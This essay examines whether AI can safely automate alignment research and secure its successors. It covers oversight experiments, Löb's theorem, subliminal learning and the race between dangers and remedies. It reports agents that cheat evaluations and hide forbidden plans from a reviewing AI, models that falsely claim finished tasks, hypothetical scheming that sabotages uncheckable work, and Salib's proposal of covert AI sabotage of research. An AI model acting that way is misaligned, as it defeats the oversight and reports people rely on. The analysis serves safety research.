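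The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends such a plan in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He borrows Leike's term *alignment MVP* (from "minimum viable product") for an AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Carlsmith argues that people should aim for this first. If they could align a superintelligence by themselves, they could also build this less ambitious system and finish faster with its help. If they couldn't, they might still be able to build an alignment MVP. He points out that everyone expects AI to gradually take over the work of making AI more capable, rather than people designing a superintelligence by hand, and he thinks the same could happen with making it safe.

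Carlsmith accepts that the plan would be circular if people needed a lot of help from an alignment MVP to build one. He is cautiously optimistic that they don't. He thinks they mainly need much more of the experimental work they already do. By analogy, engineers may be able to build an AI that does physics without doing much physics themselves.

The plan depends on a period when AI systems are capable enough to do a lot of useful safety research but can't yet do catastrophic harm, given the precautions around them. Carlsmith called this the "sweet spot" in an earlier essay, *AI for AI Safety*. His reason for expecting such a period is that an AI that could take control away from humanity would probably also be able to do alignment research as well as the top experts, so somebody would probably have had such an AI for at least a while before anyone lost control.

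From this we can infer something about the order of events but little about the time between them. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does now, a two-year gap would shrink to about ten weeks. The order isn't certain either. An AI exceptionally good at hacking or manipulation might do irreversible harm while its judgement about research was still mediocre. Carlsmith considers a lack of time one of the most serious ways the plan could fail, and he wants developers to hold back the growth of capabilities even if they succeed in automating safety research.

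Some defenders of the plan suggest a less demanding standard, under which developers could hand over the work once AI systems were more capable and more trustworthy than the human researchers they replaced. This would make the project safer, since human researchers also make mistakes, leak secrets and try to please their colleagues. Developers could test capability by leaving a year's safety research out of an AI's training data and asking it to rediscover the results. Trustworthiness is harder to test, because an AI that hides its aims may behave perfectly in every test. Even if AI systems met both conditions, the project might still be very dangerous, for example if they cut the chance of disaster only from 30% to 20%.

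### Checking work one could not have done

People can often check an answer that they couldn't have found. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not a prime number by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. He said it had taken him three years of Sundays to find these factors, but a patient schoolchild can check the multiplication in an afternoon. The check works however clever or dishonest the person who found the factors was. If all alignment research could be checked this way, the circularity objection would fail.

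Carlsmith divides research according to how people can judge it. The examples in the table are from alignment.

| How people judge the work | Example |
|---|---|
| By whether a number improves | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| By experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out whether a model trained to write insecure code also misbehaves in other ways |
| By argument alone | Deciding whether an untested plan for controlling a superintelligence is sound |

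He uses the term *conceptual research* for work that people can judge only by argument. His standard examples are philosophy and long-range forecasting, where people still disagree about the big questions. Even abstract work falls outside this category if a test is available when people have to judge it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions.

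Carlsmith expects that building a safe superintelligence will require conceptual research, and that AI will have to do some of it. He would therefore automate the testable research first, then use it to find better ways of judging the conceptual research. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether an AI's help lets those people catch them. Or physicists who don't know string theory could try to reproduce recent results in that field with help from an AI that hasn't seen those results. In both cases somebody knows the right answer, so researchers can measure how well the method of checking works. They would then have to hope that it works as well on questions nobody can answer yet.

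*Scalable oversight* methods use AI to help people judge the work of AI. Two AI systems might debate a claim in front of a human judge, or an AI might break a hard question into easier parts. Carlsmith doubts that these methods can always make up for people's lack of expertise. A huge team of people with no training in physics probably couldn't judge new work in string theory, no matter how many small parts it was divided into. But he notes that the plan begins with research at the level of top human experts, which is much easier to judge than the work of a superintelligence.

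People can also judge work by who produced it. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't have made up such a good story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be almost worthless as evidence. So a check that works well on one AI may fail on a more capable one, even if their work looks identical.

To predict how an AI will behave on tasks that people can't check, researchers could train it on easy problems and test it on harder ones that they can still check. Carlsmith admits that this fails if the AI is *scheming*, which roughly means hiding its real aims to gain power. Such an AI could do honest work on every problem that people can check and sabotage the rest. In 2025, he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the day were scheming, and plausible that the first AI systems able to do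 top-level alignment research wouldn't be either.

### Experiments with weak supervisors

OpenAI's Superalignment team looked for a way to study this before superhuman systems existed. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues used a weak AI model to play the part of the human supervisor. They trained a model about as capable as GPT-2 on a task, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. If GPT-4 simply copied its supervisor, it would learn the mistakes as well. The team measured how much better it did with the *performance gap recovered*:

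PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (student's best score − supervisor's score)

The student's best score is its score when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the student's best score is 90%, the PGR is 0.5.

On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap. Adding a training term that encouraged it to keep its own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. Without this term, it recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer. So a strong model can sometimes learn what its supervisor was trying to teach despite the supervisor's mistakes, but how well this works depends heavily on the task.

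The experiment also had advantages that people supervising a superintelligence would lack. GPT-4 had already been trained on a vast amount of text by people who could do these language tasks, so the weak labels may mostly have elicited abilities it already had. There is no comparable body of text by people who know how to align a superintelligence. The team also needed correct labels to work out the student's best score, so nobody could calculate the PGR for a task where the right answers are unknown.

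In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues measured how often weaker models successfully oversaw stronger ones in four games. They reported results for a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability; a chess player facing an opponent rated 400 points higher can expect to score about 9%. Oversight succeeded in 51.7% of cases in a debate game, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about spotting hidden flaws in code and 9.4% in a war game. Success rates were lower still with larger gaps. The debate result suggests that a well-chosen method of oversight can make up for much of the difference in ability. But oversight in the debate game still failed about half the time, which is far too often for a decision that people may not be able to reverse.

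### What automated researchers have done

AI agents can already do one kind of alignment research well, which is reducing known faults in a model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten common faults of language models to fix. The faults included deception, flattery, unsupported claims, and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel and shared their results. Each agent read the literature, chose a method, trained a small model for about half an hour on a single chip, got a score and tried again, for up to two days. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model or training on the test questions.

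Each fault had three to five tests. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much the new training closed the gap between the model's score before that training and a perfect score. A model that improved from 60% to 80%, for example, closed half the gap. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, the ordinary average would be 53%, but the geometric mean would be zero. The agents therefore couldn't do well by improving the model on one test and ignoring another. They also couldn't use a method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

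The agents made progress on all ten faults. In every case, their leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The models also mostly behaved better in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The variety of tests seems to have mattered, since agents that worked towards only one test didn't find a method that carried over to others.

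For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising their own methods. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

This comparison exaggerates the agents' lead. The researchers had to submit their ideas untested, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so part of the lead is luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact, but that may only mean that people need to see results before they can improve a method. Chen and colleagues don't treat the two sets of results as directly comparable. But the agents cost about $4 an hour to run, against $150 for a researcher, so a company can afford far more attempts with them.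 Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference to their results.

The tests scored the agents' ideas, so nobody had to judge whether any of them were sound. People had already identified the faults and built or chosen the tests. The agents were also far more capable than the small models they were fixing, whereas the stepwise plan eventually needs an AI to help align a system more capable than itself.

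Chen and colleagues tried that in a smaller experiment. They had Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 (158) that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is the closest anyone has come to testing one step of the plan on a leading model. But the two-point gap in ability is very small, and the audit covered only the ten known faults. Sonnet 5 was also working directly to raise the audit score, so 65% probably overstates how well it aligned the model in general.

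The main study found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed proposals. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result, but other cheating may have gone undetected. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, checked the code and confirmed the suspected cases of cheating, so any blind spot it has could have affected all three.

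Research is harder to judge when it has no score to aim for. If AI agents took on a question that a few people had already answered in unpublished work, those people would be better placed than almost anyone to recognise a poor answer. Nobody will have that advantage when an AI works on a question that no person has studied.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute, assumes that the AI systems doing the research aren't scheming and that their work produces what looks like a solution. It argues that people could still end up confident that a dangerous system is safe.

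Training can hide an AI's errors from the people who review its work. Suppose an AI makes a hundred kinds of mistake in its research and human reviewers can recognise ninety of them. If the reviewers mark down every mistake they recognise, training may eventually remove all ninety kinds, and the work will look perfect to them while the other ten remain. If the AI can also learn to make a mistake less obvious instead of avoiding it, the reviewers may miss even more.

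AI can also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file with "scheming test" in its name. A model that sees the name will know it is being tested and may behave better than usual. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake.

Current models give false impressions of their work. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. The companies could measure this because they knew the tasks were impossible, an advantage they would not have with a research question whose answer they didn't know.

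Even if every study is correct as far as it goes, people may add up the evidence wrongly. Suppose that they begin with a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and that AI researchers then run ten studies. A model that isn't scheming passes every study, and a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each one. If the studies are independent, the chance that a model that passes all ten is scheming is

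(1/2)¹⁰ / (1 + (1/2)¹⁰) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that lets a scheming model pass every time. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 9%, around ninety times as high. Another hundred studies based on the same theory would hardly reduce it, because almost all the remaining doubt is about the theory. Bowkis and colleagues point out that automated research is particularly prone to this problem, because copies of one AI share the same training and could easily share false assumptions.

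Scientists usually correct such errors eventually. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. They gave up the belief after experiments and a better theory counted against it, and it did no harm in the meantime. But a false belief that a superintelligence is safe could lead people to release it, and they might not get a chance to correct the mistake. Carlsmith makes the same contrast with capabilities research, where people can usually try again after a failed training run.

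Defenders of the stepwise plan can answer that this is why they want small steps. If people wrongly conclude that a fairly weak system is safe, it will probably misbehave in a way they survive, and they can then find the error in their reasoning. This works as long as the mistakes show up while systems are too weak to do much harm. It doesn't help with a fault that appears only in much more capable systems, or with one that a system has reason to hide until then. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a related limit on their method, since their agents can't work on a fault that nobody has built a test for.

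Scalable oversight doesn't yet solve the problem either. Bowkis and colleagues argue that breaking a safety decision into smaller questions still leaves some that need difficult judgements, such as how much an experiment on a weak model shows about a strong one. People then have to combine the answers, and existing methods don't deal properly with answers that depend on the same assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on research finished after an AI's training data ended, so that people know the answer but the AI hasn't seen it. They also suggest having AI researchers condense a large body of work into a few new studies that people have time to check.

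Even excellent reviewers would struggle to find enough time. If AI agents completed 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, and a person took only ten minutes to check each one, a company would need more than 200 full-time reviewers. GovAI warns that people may have little or no oversight of automated AI research. They might still have to approve each new system without real knowledge of the work behind it.

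*Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that people may become complacent because the handover may seem to go well at first. If reviewers find fewer and fewer mistakes in the AI's work, the AI may be getting more reliable, or its mistakes may be getting harder to find. A company could plant errors in the work and measure how many its reviewers catch, but this would only test the kinds of error it thought to plant.

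## Whether a superintelligent system could secure its own successors

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would soon be designing successors more capable than themselves. Like people, they would then be relying on minds more capable than their own. A system couldn't foresee its successor's particular actions, just as a club player can't foresee a chess champion's particular moves. To solve the problem of misaligned AI, superintelligent systems would have to solve it for their own successors too.

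### Why a system would care what its successor wants

Suppose a system scores a point for every patient it cures, and could rewrite its scoring rule to get a million points for doing nothing. The change looks excellent if the system judges the future by the new rule, but terrible if it judges by its present one, because it would stop curing patients. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent anticipates the effects of its changes and judges them by its current goals. Such an agent would want its successors to share those goals, whether or not the goals were good.

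If it can't make sure of that, it may prefer not to build a successor at all. The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, takes the usual reasons for people to fear a more capable AI and applies them to an AI that could build one. (He uses words like "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.)

Salib's example is a system that makes paper clips. It could give its successor a copy of its own programmed objective, but if that objective counts only the clips a system makes itself, the two will compete for the same metal. Even if they shared a single score, a system trained on an objective may learn to pursue something else. Salib describes an AI that learned to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were always scarce. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, though half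 were useless. In the same way, the first paper-clip system might have learned to value bending metal, and its successor might learn to value casting it. The successor would make more paper clips but fail by the first system's standards.

Salib then predicts the order in which AI will gain three abilities. Recognising the danger of a misaligned successor should come first, since most people can understand it. Improving AI should come next, because only a few experts can do it, and aligning the improved AI should come last, because nobody can do that yet. A system with only the first two abilities would refuse to improve AI further. Salib therefore expects progress to level off for a time around human level, at least if the AI systems get to decide, giving people a chance to solve alignment first. If alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, progress would not pause, but people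 could then expect to solve alignment soon, since they can already improve AI.

### Would caution stop an explosion?

Some improvements hardly threaten a system's goals. A system could rewrite the code that multiplies its matrices, check that the outputs were the same as before, and run faster with its goals unchanged. In reply to a similar point about hardware, Salib says that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities, and that people might notice it building a chip factory. The second objection doesn't apply to more efficient code, which needs no factory. The standard growth model describes this kind of improvement, so an explosion of efficiency could happen even if every system refused to build a smarter successor.

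A system might also build a successor without being sure that it would share its goals. Suppose the system expects to achieve 10% of what it wants by staying as it is and 90% with a successor that shares its goals, while a successor with different goals would achieve none of it. Building the successor is then the better bet if the chance of shared goals is above one in nine. A system that expects people to replace it next year has even less to lose. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal, though people may not like the changes they make.

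Salib's argument is also limited to systems that pursue goals of their own and are aware of those goals. He excludes tools that have no model of their own goals, though he warns that people could use them to improve AI. The models now helping to build their successors at Anthropic and OpenAI work under human direction, so their behavior is not a test of his prediction.

Competition is another difficulty, because systems that hold back may fall behind those that don't. Salib suggests that AI systems could cooperate better than people do, perhaps by showing each other their code, if they could understand it. They might also slow human research by corrupting data and planting bugs. He presents this sabotage as a way for AI to save people from superintelligence, but a system willing to secretly sabotage its makers' work would already be badly out of control.

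### A machine that proves its changes are useful

A system that could prove its successor was better wouldn't have to gamble. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a system, the *Gödel machine*, which he named after the logician Kurt Gödel. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, set out its design. One part of the machine works on its task while another searches for proofs about the machine itself. The proofs start from axioms that describe its hardware, its original software, its environment and the value of different outcomes. The machine may rewrite any of its software, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after it proves that

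expected value of switching now > expected value of continuing to search

The machine might find a better rewrite if it keeps searching, so it won't take a small improvement when waiting for a larger one is worth more. Each change it makes is therefore the best choice by its own standard, as long as its axioms are right.

The drawback is that the machine has to pass up any improvement it can't prove is one. Zhang and colleagues note that practical systems inspired by it, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, test their changes on benchmarks instead of proving them. Proof is even harder when the change is a new reasoner that will act on its own proofs.

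### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), where they studied agents that approve successors very similar to themselves, in a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* (2015) describes the aim as reliable reasoning about future versions that may be far more intelligent than the reasoner.

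Suppose that every agent acts only after proving that the action is safe. A designer can't check its successor's future actions one by one, because it doesn't know what they will be. It can try a general argument:

1. The successor will do only what it has proved to be safe.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

Step 2 is the problem. If the designer and successor both reason in the same formal theory, T, the designer has to prove within T that whatever T proves is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this is impossible for any consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic. He proved that if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P. If T proved that conditional for every statement P, it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and so be inconsistent.

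The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true". If we add the assumption that P is false, the larger theory proves that T doesn't prove P. This larger theory is inconsistent only if T proves P, so it also proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result it must then be inconsistent, which means that T proves P.

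A designer can still accept a finished proof, which it can check line by line. The difficulty is trusting proofs that the successor hasn't found yet. If the designer insisted on checking each proof as it arrived, the successor could act no faster than the designer could check.

A designer can still trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. The table follows three generations, beginning with the strongest.

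| System | Theory it reasons in | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| A | B's theory, plus "whatever B's theory proves is true" | B |
| B | C's theory, plus "whatever C's theory proves is true" | C |
| C | Ordinary arithmetic and some facts about the world | Only one with a still weaker theory |

A can approve B and B can approve C, but C can't approve a fourth system that reasons as C does. Engineers could start with a hundred extra assumptions instead of two, but each handover would use one up. C might have better hardware than A and find proofs much faster, but it would have fewer grounds for trusting other reasoners, even though it would have to judge the most capable successor.

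### Proposed ways out

Löb's theorem is about proof, but an agent might settle for being very confident. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities. They study agents that do what they would have wanted to commit to in advance, and sketch proofs that, under certain conditions, such agents have no reason to modify themselves.

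In the simplest of these proofs, the agent chooses its response to every possible situation at once, so it never has to trust a later decision. In a more realistic version, the agent knows how it will make a later decision but not what it will decide. This proof allows each self-modification to change only one decision, and it assumes that the agent estimates the value of its later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They say even the improved results they hope for would be "woefully unrealistic".

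An agent of this kind also needs a sensible way to be unsure about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, but no real system does. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) treats probabilities as prices in an imaginary market where programs trade shares in statements. A share pays a dollar if its statement is true, so before anyone has calculated a distant digit of π, a share in "it is a 7" should cost about ten cents. The method sets prices so that no program with a reasonable running time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices stayed wrong in the same way, some program would exploit the error forever, so the method has to correct them.

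A system that reasons like this comes to trust its own later beliefs. Roughly, if it learns that it will later assign a statement a probability of 80%, it assigns the statement about 80% now. The system avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem because this trust doesn't require it to prove its own consistency.

But the guarantee applies to the long run. A trader can still make a limited profit, and Demski and colleagues point out that the system's early beliefs can be almost anything. The system may therefore make serious mistakes before its beliefs settle down, and one disastrous successor could be enough to end the process. The method is also far too slow to use. The trust applies to later beliefs of the same system, whereas an intelligence explosion would probably involve new designs. Logical induction also doesn't include a method for choosing actions, and Demski and colleagues are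 still looking for a version that would support the kind of decision-making they study.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system could judge its successor only by simulating it for a limited number of steps. This test might catch a program that crashes or gives wrong answers, but it would miss one that starts to misbehave after the simulation ends.

### What training passes on

Neither present systems nor the companies that train them can prove that their successors will be safe. Developers often train new models on text from older ones, and an older model's traits can pass to a new one through data that seems unrelated to those traits.

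Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed answers that weren't plain lists of numbers and trained a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the rest. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. In another experiment, the model that wrote the numbers had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The team removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the model trained on the remaining lists still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time. Models trained on numbers from ordinary models did so less than 1% of the time.

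The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting points. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if two models start with the same weights, a small enough training step on the first model's outputs can't move the second further from the first, whatever the outputs are about. The experiments were artificial, since the second model trained on little except the number lists, and nobody knows how well more complicated traits would spread this way. A company might avoid the problem by training each new model from scratch instead of refining the same one.

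Cloud and colleagues also found that an AI asked to inspect the data couldn't reliably detect the hidden trait. A system could therefore pass on a fault without detecting it, and a reviewer might find nothing wrong with the training data. The system could pass on good traits the same way, but the effect would be least reliable when the successor has a really new design, which is when the designer would most need it.

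Better self-knowledge might help a system secure its successors. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that AI can sustain self-improvement without people only above an *introspection threshold*, where it can simulate its own workings, judge the results and change itself accordingly. They borrow the idea from von Neumann, who thought that machines below a certain complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build equally or more complex ones. To argue that current language models fall short, they cite, among other evidence, studies in which models that revise their own work stop improving after a few rounds. There is also no evidence that deployed models can inspect and change all their own weights.

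This threshold may not be much of a barrier to an intelligence explosion. The proof that a system needs a complete internal description of itself assumes that nobody gives the system its own code, but an AI company could easily do so. Zhang and colleagues would say such a system wasn't fully autonomous. It could still do most of the research behind its successor, just as human researchers improve AI without being able to simulate their own brains.

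They also argue that a self-modifying program can't permanently protect a safety rule written in its own code, because some series of changes would remove it. But their proof uses a program that accepts every change. A system that judged changes by its present goals might never make the first change in such a series.

### Does greater intelligence make the problem easier?

A single failure to secure a successor may affect every later one. A misaligned system that set out to corrupt its successors, as Ord fears, would only have to make them unsafe. It would not have to give them its own goals, which might be as hard for it as alignment is for people. Goals that drift gradually and by accident may be just as hard to restore. In an online discussion of his argument, Salib says that a successor whose goals had drifted would not want to return to the original ones, because it would want to preserve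 its new ones.

Suppose each handover has a 1% chance of going wrong and nobody can repair the damage. After fifty generations, the chance that the original goals have survived is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Taking smaller steps doesn't necessarily help. If the designers replace each step with ten smaller ones and the risk per step falls to 0.1%, the chance of survival is still about 60%. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves with every generation, the goals have about a 98% chance of surviving however many generations there are. Greater intelligence therefore has to reduce the risk quickly. Half of the total risk in the last example comes from the first handover, when the designer is least capable.

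There are good reasons to think the risk would fall. A superintelligent system might understand a neural network as well as a programmer understands a short program, or design successors in a form that is easier to check. It could spend the equivalent of centuries studying one change. People, by contrast, may have to make the first handovers in a hurry, with systems they barely understand.

The opposing argument is that each designer's advantages over people may be irrelevant, because its successor has the same advantages and more. Löb's theorem supports this up to a point. It applies to stronger theories as well as weaker ones, so no system, however intelligent, can prove that all its own methods of proof are sound. But mathematicians trust arithmetic without such a proof, and an engineer can have good reasons to trust a machine without being certain of it. The theorem is therefore a poor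 reason to expect the practical risk to stay the same from one generation to the next.

A superintelligent system would probably be better than people at securing its successors, though nobody knows how much better. That would help people only if the system's own goals were good, because a misaligned system with the same skill could make its goals just as permanent. A well-aligned system that wasn't sure its successor would be aligned could decline to build it, but it might not be able to wait long if a rival was willing to take the risk.

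## Whether remedies would arrive as fast as dangers

The order in which dangers and remedies arrive matters a great deal, because even a superintelligent system that people can trust, and whose successors stay trustworthy, could come too late. It couldn't prevent a pandemic that began a year before anyone built it. Nor could it easily restore a country's elections if someone had used a weaker AI to seize power and now controlled the stronger one.

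If everything sped up equally, dangers and remedies would still arrive in the same order. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, illustrates this with a thought experiment. If everything in the past century had happened ten times as fast, events would have taken the same course, only sooner. But people can't think, learn or negotiate ten times as fast. A closer comparison would be a century with the same inventions in which everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, and at ten times the speed it would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that if American leaders had had only 24 hours to decide, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

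### How dangers could get ahead

GovAI's September 2026 paper calculates that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if returns to research stay as high as some past estimates and nothing else slows progress. It describes several ways people could be unable to keep up.

AI could bring biological and cyber attacks forward by years, which would leave less time to prepare or to agree not to develop some technologies. The order in which AI gains its abilities could make this worse. A model might learn enough biology to help someone make a weapon before its developer has worked out how to stop it from helping.

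Automating research also weakens oversight, because people who no longer do the research gradually lose the expertise to recognise faults. They would then take longer to understand each change to the systems they are responsible for, even as those changes came faster.

If a state seems about to gain a decisive lead in military research, its rivals have a reason to threaten or attack it before it does. The prospect of superintelligence could therefore cause a war before any superintelligence existed to advise people on how to avoid one.

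GovAI presents all this as uncertain. AI may become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it does at everything else, which would give society more time. Even a system that was superhuman at everything would need time to run experiments, obtain special materials and comply with regulations. But these delays would slow remedies as well as dangers, so the question is which they would slow more.

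### What intelligence can't speed up

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that once intelligence is plentiful, other things will limit what it can achieve, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He lists five such limits, and the last column of the table applies them to making a vaccine.

| Limit | Amodei's example | Making a vaccine |
|---|---|---|
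| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Trials have to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond |
| Need for data | Physicists lack the data to choose between theories of particles | Doctors know little about a new disease until they have seen many cases |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead | Nobody can calculate every side effect in advance |
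| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials | Regulators have to approve the vaccine, and people have to accept it |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Not the main obstacle here |

Suppose somebody uses AI to design a dangerous pathogen in a few days. Amodei's limits apply to this person too, because someone must still make the pathogen in a laboratory, and laboratory work often fails. But once the pathogen is loose, the attacker has nothing more to do. GovAI points out that a virus copies and spreads itself, while people must manufacture a vaccine, deliver it and administer it to one person at a time before it helps.

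Another AI might design the vaccine within a day, but design is only a small part of the work. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, much faster than usual, and Amodei thinks about two months would arguably have been enough. If an outbreak has infected 100 people when doctors notice it and the total doubles every five days, it reaches about 400,000 after 60 days and about 100 million after 100 days. (Real outbreaks slow down as people stay at home or become immune.) At that growth rate, cutting the design time from two weeks to one day would make the outbreak about a sixth as large when the vaccine arrived. That would save many lives, but any further gain would have to come from faster trials, manufacturing and delivery.

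Amodei thinks AI would gradually find ways around most of these limits, except the laws of physics. For example, it could help improve the clinical trial system, or develop laboratory models good enough to make some trials unnecessary. He allows about a year from start to finish for a very effective new drug. That delay hardly matters if the goal is to cure most diseases within ten years, but it could be disastrous in an epidemic. The gap between danger and remedy would probably be widest early on, before AI had found ways around these limits.

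### Which problems can wait?

A sceptic might see no reason to prepare for any of this. If superintelligence is misaligned and takes over, other preparations won't matter, and if it is aligned, it can deal with the remaining problems better than people can. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. If AI will soon transform the search for new drugs, a laboratory that tests candidates by hand today will add little in the long run. They also expect nanotechnology to come late enough that most preparation for it can wait, though they would like a few people to study it now.

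To separate these problems from the urgent ones, their paper in effect asks three questions:

1. Will the problem arrive before AI that can deal with it?
2. Will a good opportunity to deal with it disappear before then?
3. Could work done now bring the help sooner, or get it to the people who need it?

A problem can safely wait only if all three answers are no.

A seizure of power could easily happen before superintelligence is available to help prevent it. AI needs less ability to help already powerful people take over a country than to take over by itself. If those people succeeded, they would control any superintelligence that came later and would be unlikely to use it to remove themselves from power. People can sometimes postpone other problems. For example, countries could agree not to send probes to settle other star systems until they have had time to consider it with superintelligent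 advice.

Other opportunities disappear while people wait. Treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms could affect how many armed drones they build later.

Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence, and one has a four-in-five chance of winning and the other one-in-five. Each values a share s of the world's resources at √s, so each further gain matters less. A guaranteed fifth is worth about 0.45 to the weaker country, while a one-in-five chance of everything is worth only 0.2. The stronger country also gains from a deal, because a guaranteed four-fifths is worth about 0.89 and a four-in-five chance of everything is worth 0.8. But once the stronger country has won, it holds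 everything, worth 1, and would lose by sharing. An earlier promise to share helps only if the winner keeps it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard.

Judging whether remedies would arrive as fast as dangers requires forecasting when different technologies will arrive, which people have often gotten wrong. If AI turned out to be unusually good at simulating molecules, for example, nanotechnology might come early. Preparing for a problem that superintelligence would have solved wastes some effort, but that is a smaller mistake than waiting for help that comes too late, after which there may not be another chance.

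### Giving defenders a head start

Defenders will also have AI, and they can use it before an attack happens. Forethought suggests collecting data now that would let developers train specific useful abilities sooner, and preparing well-defined problems for AI to work on as soon as it is able. During an intelligence explosion, getting a defensive tool even two months earlier could be very valuable.

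Defenders can also do slow physical work in advance. A government that builds a vaccine factory before an outbreak doesn't have to wait for one while people are dying. Better monitoring would also help by letting the response start earlier. In the example above, starting 15 days earlier would make the outbreak an eighth of the size when the vaccine arrived.

Help from AI also has to reach the people who make decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse pointed out in 2025 that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. They added that governments can already get better advice from impartial experts, but often choose advisers for loyalty or personal connections.

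Defence may have its best chance in computer security. GovAI thinks attack and defence could keep pace there because AI can speed up most of the work on both sides. Some evidence from 2026 supports this. After a research model gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. The exercise also revealed a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool.

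Brotli's developers had already corrected the underlying error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk. But they didn't release a new version, so most users went without the fix for more than half a year. The developers had no reason to hurry until OpenAI told them about the danger. They have since released updated versions, but the organisations that use the tool still have to install them. GovAI notes that human procedures can slow defenders down even in computer security.

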